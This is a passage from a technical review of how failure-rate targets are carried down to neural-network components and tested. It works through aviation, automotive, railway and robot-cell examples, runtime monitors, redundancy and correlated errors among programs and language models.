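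Zhao and colleagues suggest that a belief of 90 per cent could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods, or from the record of similar products. The second source requires a lot of testing. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, someone who starts in ignorance and sees a development method succeed in all n attempts should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight successes give 90 per cent, but to know that each of the eight earlier networks met the goal of 0.001, someone would have had to put each through 2,995 trials.

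That cost falls only on the first few products, and a company that makes many similar detectors might recover it. It would still have to show that the ninth detector is similar enough to the other eight, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of similarity between software products.

### Conditions that tests of a network must meet

Trials support a failure-rate claim only if they resemble real use, are independent of each other, reliably distinguish correct outputs from failures, and all test the same unchanged network. Each of these conditions is hard to meet for learned components.

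Trials must represent the conditions where the network will be used. The network from the robot example, with failure probabilities of 0.005 at plant 1 and 0.1 at plant 2, has a 22 per cent chance of passing all 299 trials at plant 1. A company that relied on this result at plant 2 would claim SIL 2 for a network that fails there in one of every ten entries. Test pictures must also be absent from the training data, or the test will partly measure what the network has memorised.

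The cell method of Zhao, Huang and colleagues reduces this problem because the tester can reweight the results for each plant. The tester can also stage extra trials in cells that matter but rarely occur.

The number of trials needed grows with the number of cells. Showing by the zero-failure rule that each of 1,000 cells has a failure probability below 0.01 would take 299,000 trials. If all inputs in a small cell have the same right answer, developers can save labelling work by using a program to vary one labelled picture many times and check whether the network's output changes. These variations test inputs similar to pictures the developers already have, so they reveal little about kinds of pictures that nobody collected.

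Thirty workers who each enter the cell ten times give 300 entries. If the network either always or never recognises a given worker, those entries amount to only 30 independent trials, which is just enough for a claim at the upper limit of SIL 1.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to assessors who doubt that trials are independent. In its SIL 4 example, the assessor starts out 75 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most 0.00001. Failure-free tests at first raise the assessor's confidence that the probability is below 0.0001. But if the assessor suspects at all that results come in runs, this confidence eventually falls as more passes arrive, because a very long run of passes begins to look like a sign that the tests are too easy or that nobody is noticing the failures.

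Confidence does not decline in this way if the software may contain no faults at all, but doubt about independence still limits how high it can rise. If the assessor starts 70 per cent sure that a program is perfect, a doubt about independence of more than about 3.7 per cent keeps confidence below 95 per cent however long testing continues. Salako and Zhao do not expect the machine learning in automated cars to be free of faults, so the decline applies to a network. They also found that a few isolated failures can leave the assessor more confident in the end than no failures would, because they are evidence that the tests can expose failures.

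Testing a failure rate requires a reliable way to decide whether each trial passed. For a pressure shutdown, a gauge shows whether the valve closed in time. For recorded pictures, a person usually decides whether a worker was present, and the pictures that confuse networks can also confuse people. If reviewers overlook one in five of the network's misses, a network with a failure probability of 0.01 appears to have one of 0.008, and the number of trials needed rises from 299 to 373. Staged entries avoid this problem because the engineers know that somebody walked in.

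Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated how much more testing an update requires in their driving example, where the old version has completed its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. At 99 per cent certainty it needs another 19 million miles. At 80 per cent it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, partly because the assessor's strong initial belief was about the old version. A developer who retrains every month and cannot show that each update is harmless will never complete a long test.

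Strigini accepts that such assumptions normally fail in practice, but considers the calculation worth doing. It shows how much evidence a claim would need under the best conditions, and people continue to claim high safety with much less evidence.

### Whether high confidence requires understanding

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing has never been the main reason to trust critical systems. Engineers trust an aircraft's flight controls because they understand the design, have looked for its hazards, and can explain how they removed or controlled each one. This gives them confidence that few or no faults remain, and testing adds to that confidence.

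They calculate that, without other information, n hours without failure give an even chance of another n. If engineers already understand the system well enough to be 95 per cent confident that it has no faults, conservative Bayesian inference lets them expect about another 10n hours without failure. A manufacturer can then proceed in stages, testing for 10,000 hours to justify the first 100,000 hours of service and using that experience to justify the next stage.

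Bloomfield and Rushby do not think a neural network can have this starting point. Its developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment on a limited set of examples, and nobody understands in enough detail how it works internally. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore trust the network as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can assure conventionally. They concede that this is difficult when a guard itself has to perceive the world, as a guard against missed pedestrians would have to.

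Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of automated vehicles, objects to approval in stages when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts staged approval when there is a justified belief at the start. They acknowledge that early users bear a higher estimated risk than later ones, but consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable at every stage. For a network without a justified starting belief, Koopman's objection supports Bloomfield and Rushby's conclusion.

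Other engineers seek assurance for the network itself through careful training, analysis and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the trustworthiness perspective and place it at the other end of a spectrum, with most real systems in between. They object that its supporters often fail to assess realistically how much confidence is needed given the possible harm. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) takes a middle position. It argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse, and that statistical evaluation could in theory replace them but remains controversial.

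The amount of testing needed depends most on the target failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly have in mind rates near 10⁻⁹ per hour, where the arithmetic supports their argument. For less demanding targets, they give a larger role to statistical testing and operating experience, combined with some analysis. They warn that even a failure probability of 0.001 is hard to establish, because the tester has to reproduce the real conditions and judge every result correctly.

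Zhao and colleagues give the example of a vehicle for restricted industrial or agricultural sites, with a moderate target of one failure per 1,000 miles. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that the rate is ten times lower needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles. Without any initial belief about the rate, the zero-failure rule requires about 3,000 miles, which a small company can drive in a few weeks.

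A person detector that has to reach SIL 1 or SIL 2 on rare demands is in the same position. Its developer can stage 299 entries, or several times that number, with different people, clothes and lighting, and can count the failures without understanding the network's parameters, but must understand the plant well enough to know which entries to stage. A determined company could still stage the 2,995 entries for SIL 3, but a small error about the conditions matters more at that level. If 1 in 500 real entries is of a kind that nobody staged and that the network misses, the true failure probability is at least 0.002, and the function cannot reach SIL 3 however many staged entries it passes.

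## Worked examples that carry a system target down to a network

Before a company can count a network's failures, engineers have to convert the system's safety target into a limit on the network's errors. A hazard analysis gives the target in harmful events per hour or per flight, while developers measure the network's wrong answers per picture. Published examples show this conversion for an aircraft, a car at a stop sign and a car that brakes for pedestrians.

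### An aircraft that must not pass a no-entry sign

Civil aviation has counterparts to both parts of a SIL. A development assurance level (DAL) sets how rigorously engineers must develop a function or component, from A, where failure has the most severe consequences, to E, where it has none. A quantitative safety objective is an upper limit on the average probability of a harmful event, usually per flight or flight hour. More severe failures require a stricter DAL and a lower limit. In conventional aircraft, engineers pass the numerical limits down only to hardware, and software gets only a DAL. Pai expects regulators to require both a DAL and a numerical limit for learned components.

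Pai's example is an emergency braking system that uses a camera to detect no-entry signs while the aircraft taxis. The calculation covers only the system's alert to the crew, not its automatic braking. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the alert is a backup and its malfunction is classed as "minor", meaning that it slightly reduces safety margins. The limit for a minor failure is 0.001 per flight hour.

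A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an event, then assigns 0.0004 per flight to signs that the network misses. An aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the figure to 0.0002. Pai states this limit per taxi operation but applies it to a single sign in the calculation that follows.

The network gets 12 images of each sign. This number comes from an earlier case study of the same system, which based it on a taxi speed of 30 knots, a pilot reaction time of three seconds, the aircraft's braking and a maximum detection distance of 85 metres. At that speed the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to take the 12 images.

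The software behind the network confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. The system therefore misses a sign only if the network misses it in seven or more. If the images are independent trials, each with a miss probability p, the chance of this is

Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The sum equals 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai chooses the stricter value of 0.1, for which the first three terms are

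0.0000468 + 0.0000032 + 0.0000002 ≈ 0.00005.

A system could therefore miss only one sign in 20,000 (0.00005), a quarter of the permitted 0.0002, even with a network that misses one image in ten.

### What happens when images fail together

The result depends almost entirely on the images being independent, and 12 images taken within 1.2 seconds are not. Suppose the images fall into groups, and the network gets every image in a group right or every one wrong, and still gets each group wrong one time in ten.

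| How the 12 images behave | Chance of missing the sign | Compared with the limit of 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.00005 | a quarter of the limit |
| Six groups of two | 0.0013 | about 6 times the limit |
| Four groups of three | 0.0037 | about 18 times the limit |
| One group of 12 | 0.1 | 500 times the limit |

The miss rate per image is 0.1 in every row, so a developer who measured only that rate could not tell these networks apart. If more than one sign in 5,000 is of a kind that the network misses in every image, the system exceeds the limit of 0.0002, however well the network detects the others.

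Pai uses the binomial model only to set the requirements and does not allow engineers to verify them with it. Pai also argues that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so any network that verifiably meets the requirements will meet the safety objective.

That does not follow from the requirement on single images, as the last row of the table shows. It holds only because Pai's list of requirements also includes the original limit of 0.0002, which must then be tested directly. By the zero-failure rule, this takes about 15,000 independent encounters with a sign and no misses. A network with a true miss rate of one sign in 20,000 would have slightly less than an even chance of passing. The limit of 0.1 per image can help developers compare networks early on, but it cannot support the safety claim by itself.

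Pai also derives how many images a test of the per-image rate needs. The test should estimate the rate to within 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, with at most a 0.001 chance of a larger error. Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds whatever the distribution of the data, gives

n ≥ ln(2 ÷ 0.001) ÷ (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393 images.

Pai considers this number pessimistic and suggests that other methods could lower it. However, the images have to be independent, and 12 images of each of 2,200 signs might amount to only 2,200 independent results. Collecting one image per encounter would take 26,393 encounters, which is more than testing the 0.0002 limit directly would take.

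The choice of probability model matters too, though less. The earlier case study used a Poisson approximation, required only 5 detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image. With those figures, the binomial sum gives one missed sign in 2,500, twice the limit. Pai's version leaves out false alarms and assumes that nothing on the airfield resembles a no-entry sign. Pai concedes that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic and plans to add them.

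### A stop sign within 80 metres

Hawkins (2025), in the BSI guide *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies one pass of the ISO/PAS 8800 life cycle to a road-sign detector. The guide covers only the network's functional insufficiencies.

Engineers begin with a vehicle safety analysis in line with ISO 26262, which determines how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. They use this limit and the number of stop signs the car is likely to meet to calculate the permitted chance of missing any one sign. They then consider the camera's frame rate, how many detections the decision software needs, the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road. In Hawkins's example, the network must therefore detect a stop sign, in the correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.

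Hawkins gives no figure for the permitted misses per 1,000 miles and does not show the calculation, so nobody can check whether 95 per cent is strict enough. Suppose a car passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles and its network meets the requirement. If the missed frames are spread evenly across the signs, the decision software has many good frames of each sign and will probably recognise them all. But the car could drive past five signs if the missed frames all belong to the same few, for example those behind branches.

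Two further requirements are that the network reports a nonexistent stop sign in no more than about 1 per cent of frames and places real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. At ten frames a second, the limit on false detections would still allow one every ten seconds on average. Other parts of the car therefore have to filter the detections, and Hawkins mentions using the car's satellite position to judge whether a stop sign is likely.

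Hawkins then replaces the three requirements with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score, from 0 to 1, combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. The developer has to justify that 0.90 is enough to satisfy all three original requirements. It may not be, because a detector that found 90 per cent of the signs and never raised a false alarm would score 0.90 but fail the 95 per cent requirement.

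The network must also reach 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Hawkins derives requirements for the data from these. Among other things, the images must resemble those from the car's own camera, every road sign must be equally common, and every viable combination of conditions must appear.

The available data only partly meet these requirements. The 52,000 images show 43 types of sign on German roads, but the car is meant for Britain. Staff remove signs that Britain does not use, but the data still lack British signs that Germany does not have. Staff also merge rare wildlife warnings into a single class and discard surplus speed limits. The listed conditions allow up to 1,728 combinations, which leaves an average of about 30 images per combination, or less than one per sign type in each combination. Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic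 images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain.

The developers train many candidate networks, starting from one that an automated truck had used, and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. People outside the development team then assemble a separate verification set with extra images of extreme conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. The stated aim is for the network to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver, but Hawkins gives no result for human drivers at that haze level.

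The results go into a five-part assurance argument covering the safety requirements, their translation into machine learning terms, the data, the choice of model and the verification. Only the haze result measures the network's performance. Hawkins asserts the values of 95 per cent, 80 metres, 1.2 metres and 0.90, but explains what a real project would have to analyse to obtain the first three. That is acceptable in a guide to a procedure, but a developer who copied the numbers would have nothing to link them to an accident rate.

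### A pedestrian braking system with published results

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*) built SMIRK, a complete emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator, and published its code, data and safety case. When SMIRK's radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that differ too much from the training data. This is meant to stop the car from braking for objects such as traffic cones.

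The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a simple country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line. The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that calls for 34 pieces of evidence.

A hazard analysis found that missing a pedestrian could well be fatal, although the driver can still brake. Braking unnecessarily can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. Borg and colleagues took most of their numerical limits from earlier research on pedestrian detection and from an example in AMLAS, then checked in the simulator that the values were workable. They did not derive the limits from either hazard.

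The generated images showed eight simulated people, each in 616 scenarios that differed in speed, direction and distance. Three of the people appeared only in the training data and two only in the developers' own tests. The last three (a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker) appeared only in the verification data. Engineers from another company ran the final verification test on 208,884 images.

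| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as specified, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

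The first row understates the performance because the total includes images without a pedestrian. The network found 99.9 per cent of the pedestrians within 80 metres on its own, and 98 per cent with the anomaly detector.

For the last row, the written requirement is that 99 per cent of five-image sequences contain no more than one miss, which allows 1 per cent to contain more. Borg and colleagues instead tested against a limit of 3 per cent and reported a pass. The complete component's rate was 2.3 per cent, so it fails the requirement as written.

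That row also shows how much the misses cluster. The network alone missed about 0.14 per cent of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.002 per cent of the sequences would contain two or more. The observed share was 0.13 per cent, roughly 70 times higher. With the anomaly detector, the observed share was about six times the share expected if misses were independent. Some of that clustering is a design choice, because once the detector rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it in later images.

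The anomaly detector reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but increased the other hazard, missed pedestrians, from 210 to 2,972. Most of the additional misses were of the construction worker. Across all distances, misses of this figure rose from 54 to 2,600, or 3.8 per cent of its images, while misses of the woman rose only from 74 to 87. Perhaps the detector treated work clothes as an anomaly because nobody in the training data wore them. Borg and colleagues report these counts but discuss only the lower accuracy for children, which occurs mostly beyond 80 metres.

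The 208,884 test images are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from fewer than 2,000 simulated walks by three figures. The results for the worker and the woman differ by a factor of about 30, so the test tells us little about how often the network would miss a fourth figure.

Borg and colleagues also tested the whole braking system. From 2,430 possible combinations of conditions, they chose 25 pedestrian scenarios that cover every pair of values, such as a child at medium distance. They then repeated all 25 with small random changes. The system started to brake at the first opportunity in every case. It avoided a collision in 23 of the original 25 scenarios, and in the other two the pedestrian was already too close.

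The researchers chose the scenarios for coverage rather than by how often they occur, so the 50 runs are neither independent nor representative. Even if they were both, the zero-failure rule would support only a failure probability below about 0.06, which is in the SIL 1 band.

Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their simulator has few objects that a network might mistake for a person, and it gives every pedestrian the same radar signature. The anomaly detector was too unreliable within 10 metres, so they switched it off at that range. The complete component also missed about 22 per cent of pedestrians at the edge of the image. *PCICF* (2025) extends the SMIRK dataset to groups of pedestrians because scenes with one person do not represent inner-city crossings well enough.

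The industrial partners did not want their names connected with anything that might imply liability, so the project removed most traces of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens the work but argue that their evidence is sufficient for the narrow conditions they specified.

### Obstacles on railway tracks

Railway engineers usually start from a tolerable hazard rate, which is an hourly limit on hazards for each function. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares these limits with the 80 to 99 per cent accuracy typical of AI models and finds that the models fall far short. It says that railways do not currently use AI for safety-critical tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track.

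That comparison omits the step of multiplying the share of errors by how often an obstacle appears. If an obstacle appeared once in 10,000 hours and the system missed 1 per cent of obstacles, the rate of dangerous failures would be 10⁻⁶ per hour, on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. If an obstacle appeared every day, the same system would fail far too often even for SIL 1.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) carries a system target down to a neural network for driverless freight trains. It assumes that the network and a conventional image-processing program each miss 4 per cent of obstacles. A module that combines them fails only if both miss, with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. Obstacles or degraded images arrive twice a day, so one module fails about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which would be about right for one arrival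 a day.

Neither rate is low enough for SIL 1, so the design uses three modules and brakes the train as soon as they disagree. If the modules fail independently, all three miss the same obstacle about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour, which is better than SIL 4 requires. But if all three miss one obstacle in 1,000, the rate is 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and the system does not reach SIL 1. The paper treats the modules as independent because they have different training and different software. Butler and Finelli criticised the same assumption about separately written programs.

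A tolerable rate can also be based on human performance. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) collects measures of how well drivers detect obstacles, including error probabilities, reaction times and the distance at which they notice an object. A railway could require a network to do at least as well. Distance is a useful measure because trains need a long way to stop, so a network that recognises every obstacle may still do so too late.

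### Targets, frames and levels compared

| Case | Where the target comes from | How it treats related frames | Level claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pai, aircraft warning | Severity class and fault tree | Assumes independence to set the requirement, forbids the assumption in verification | No DAL |
| Hawkins, stop signs | Permitted misses per 1,000 miles, without a figure | Recognises that the car sees each sign many times, sets no limit on runs of misses | No ASIL |
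| Borg and colleagues, SMIRK | Limits from earlier research | Limits misses within five consecutive images | No ASIL |

Of the three, only Pai's chain lets a reader recalculate the figures from a stated system target down to the network. SMIRK's requirement handles related frames better, because testers can count bad sequences in a recording without assuming anything about independence. But five images at ten per second cover only half a second, and Borg and colleagues did not calculate how many bad sequences would lead to a collision.

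*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) links a system target to a network's performance using the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's software keeps tracking the vehicle if the network misses it in a few images, but loses it after nine misses in a row. Five more consecutive misses lead to a crash, so the quantity to measure is how often the network misses the vehicle 14 times in a row. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.1, this would happen once in 10¹⁴ attempts. That figure is not credible, so a tester has to look for such runs in recordings of real approaches.

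None of the three main cases ends with a claimed safety integrity level. Pai sets requirements for a network but does not report testing one. Hawkins leaves the hardware and the ASIL to other parts of the project. Borg and colleagues rate the severity and controllability of both hazards but publish no ASIL for either.

A network that met its target would not always qualify for a SIL. Pai's allocation of 0.0004 missed alerts in a four-hour flight equals 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, ten times the upper limit for SIL 1 in frequent use. That rate is tolerable because a pilot is also watching for the sign. If the designers removed the pilot, a missed alert would no longer be a minor failure, and the network's allowed failure rate would have to be lower.

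## Experiments on redundancy and runtime monitors

When no pilot or other person is monitoring the network as a backup, engineers often let a conventional device overrule it. They then claim the safety integrity level for the device, and the network operates within the limits the device enforces.

### A learned controller inside fixed limits

The best-known arrangement of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller without any guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a runtime monitor that decides which of the two is in charge. Suppose that a learned controller moves a robot arm near a worker:

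1. The learned controller proposes the next movement.
2. The monitor, which has its own laser scanner, checks whether the arm could still stop before reaching the worker.
3. If it could, the monitor passes the movement on to the motors.
4. If it could not, the safe controller takes over and brings the arm to a standstill, which is the safe state.

The monitor only has to check whether the arm can stop in time, not which movement is best. A mistake by the learned controller then delays production but does not injure anyone. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore describes the monitor's purpose as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than verifying the controller.

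In work for Hitachi, the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS tested several protective measures around a learned robot controller (*Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion*, 2026). In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure increased the share that ended safely, and all of them together did better than any one alone. Some interventions were unnecessary because the controller would have finished the task safely without them.

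Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe a similar arrangement for cars. A laser sensor and a conventional algorithm look for obstacles, and the car makes a full stop if the network has missed one. The algorithm is certain to find an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This gives the car a safe top speed. Suppose, with invented figures, that k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 m, so that the algorithm finds anything at least 0.6 m tall within 40 m. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in 40 m from about 64 km/h. To protect objects only 0.4 m tall, it has to stop within 20 m, and its top speed falls to about 43 km/h.

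The guarantee holds only if every action that the check approves is safe. The car must also start in a state from which a safe action exists, and that action must lead to another such state. The sensor and algorithm must stay within their validated conditions. Even then, the guarantee covers only whether an obstacle is present, not what kind it is.

### Where no simple check or safe state exists

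A laser sensor cannot tell a stop sign from an advertisement of the same shape. A monitor for a network that reads stop signs would have to read them too, so it would probably be a second network. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, notes that traditional monitors often assume the system perceives its surroundings correctly, and that only machine learning can solve some essential perception tasks. Simplex therefore works best where a simpler requirement, such as "detect obstacles", is enough for safety, and in those cases Salay and Czarnecki would already have questioned the need for machine learning.

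A system may also have no safe state. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a collision. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes two alternatives to stopping. The system can switch to a simpler backup that keeps it running, or continue with reduced performance, for example at a lower speed. But a backup for a landing aircraft has to be able to land it, which may be nearly as hard to assure as the original function.

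*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines when the safety argument can rest on the monitor alone, so that developers can replace the learned controller without repeating the argument. The controller must be able to reach the motors only through the monitor, the fallback needs its own safety evidence, and the monitor must observe enough to tell safe proposals from unsafe ones. If two situations look the same to the monitor but require different decisions, it will either approve something unsafe or intervene needlessly.

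They also warn that repeated attempts make it more likely that an unsafe proposal will be approved. If a statistical check wrongly approves 5 per cent of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, the probability that it approves at least one of ten unsafe proposals from a controller is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

When designers split an ISO 26262 requirement between two redundant elements, they can develop one or both to a lower grade. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted splits. For ASIL D, they allow the following combinations of monitor and network:

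| Split | Monitor | Network |
|---|---|---|
| D with no ASIL | ASIL D | QM (ordinary quality management) |
| C with A | ASIL C | ASIL A |
| B with B | ASIL B | ASIL B |

The standard also permits C with A the other way round, but developers usually want to give the network the easier task.

Each element must be able to fulfil the requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that if they are not, both inherit ASIL D. Favaro and Piovesan (2011) add in *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* that both elements must serve the same safety goal and lead to the same safe state.

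Favaro and Piovesan give the example of an electric motor that must not start by mistake when the car is above a certain speed. The designers first add a speed check to the software in the main processor. This does not lower any component's grade, because the check shares memory, an operating system and other resources with the software it is meant to guard against. They then move the check to a small separate chip with its own clock and power supply, which disables the motor above the speed limit. The chip is assigned ASIL D, and the main processor needs only QM. The targets for random hardware failures stay at the ASIL D level whichever split the designers choose.

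Designers also have to check whether a neural network and its monitor share sensors. If both use the same camera, mud on the lens can obscure the input to both. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds shared power, processors, communication and timing to the things to check, and stresses that separating the monitor from the network does not by itself assign a SIL or an ASIL to either.

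### An ASIL B monitor for an ASIL D function

Yang and Wang propose pairing a network that performs an ASIL D function with a simpler monitor that meets, for example, ASIL B. They argue that the monitor and a verified safe-state mechanism provide enough protection even if the network fails silently. But for an ASIL D function, ISO 26262 allows an ASIL B monitor only if the network also meets ASIL B, a requirement developers hope to avoid by adding a monitor. If the network is rated only QM, the pair can support an ASIL B function but not an ASIL D one.

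Their monitor also cannot fulfil the requirement by itself, because it checks the network's output instead of detecting pedestrians itself. When the network classifies an object within 30 metres as a pedestrian, the monitor checks that the network's confidence exceeds 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. The monitor can detect when a pedestrian suddenly disappears from the output, but not when the network never reported the pedestrian.

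In a driving simulator, the network failed in 31 of 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, from which Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate is at most 3.6 per cent. The same method gives a miss rate of up to 21 per cent, based on two misses in 31 failures.

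The 94 per cent detection rate is also probably optimistic. Yang and Wang defined a failure as a breach of the rule that the monitor checks, and they tuned the monitor's thresholds on both ordinary and difficult data. They report no test on types of failure left out of the tuning.

In both runs that the monitor missed, the network had labelled the pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule against labelling a pedestrian as a statue. But applying that rule requires identifying the object as a pedestrian, so the monitor would need its own pedestrian detector.

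### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

If no conventional monitor is adequate, designers can use several networks and compare their outputs. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* proposes at least three, each with a different design, different training data and a different development team. This helps only if the networks rarely fail on the same input.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the same assumption for conventional software. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared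 the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were individually reliable; six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1 per cent of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

Redundancy still helped. Suppose a system uses two of the programs and stops safely whenever they disagree, so it is in danger only when both fail. Averaged over all 351 possible pairs, Knight and Leveson's counts give about 13 joint failures per million inputs, compared with about 700 failures for a single program. The second program therefore reduced dangerous failures by a factor of about 54. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been nearly 2,000.

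Some pairs were also much worse than the average. One program failed 97 times, and on 94 of those inputs a program from the other university failed too. Some shared mistakes came from difficulties in the task. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers.

The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the experiment covered only one task. Knight and Leveson concluded that designers cannot assume the programs fail independently when they calculate the benefit of redundancy, but they did not conclude that redundancy is useless.

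### Two channels that each fail once in 100 demands

Suppose that two networks watch the same robot cell, and either can stop the robot. Each misses one person in 100. The pair fails only if both miss the same person, with a probability of

0.01 × (the share of the first network's misses that the second also misses).

If the networks are independent, this share is also 0.01.

| Of 100 people the first network misses, the second also misses | Probability that both miss a person | SIL band for this figure |
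|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 0.0001 | SIL 3 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | SIL 3 |
| 10 | 0.001 | SIL 2 |
| 50 | 0.005 | SIL 2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | SIL 1 |

If the second network misses one in ten of the people whom the first misses, the pair is only ten times better than one network, instead of 100 times, and no longer qualifies for SIL 3. Both networks might easily miss the same person if, for instance, crouching people were rare in both sets of training pictures.

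*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* recommends building one channel without AI and checking independence with a statistical test. The first recommendation is sensible because a conventional program is less likely to share a weakness that comes from training data. The second requires more data than testing each network separately. Testing each network against a limit of 0.01 takes 299 entries, but if both networks miss the same person once in 1,000 entries, a test of that size will show no joint failure about 74 per cent of the time. Testing the pair directly against a limit of 0.0001 takes 29,956 entries, the same number a single network would need at that limit.

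### Shared errors among language models

According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made it much cheaper to write extra versions of a program, and people have begun experimenting with many versions again. Designers can also ask several language models the same question and compare the answers. In both cases, the benefit depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

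*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
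| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

These percentages count only questions that both models got wrong, so they measure how often a comparison would fail to expose a joint error, not how often joint errors occur. On Helm, a system that stopped when two models disagreed would have missed an average of 60 per cent of their joint errors. On yes-or-no questions it would miss all of them, because two wrong answers are always the same.

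A Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on nearly all of these. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to agree more on their errors.

More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Part of this may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, because good models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. But if the pattern holds for newer models, better models will make fewer mistakes, but comparing their answers will not be a better safeguard.

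A language model that judges another model's answers has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

### Tests of monitors on errors and unfamiliar inputs

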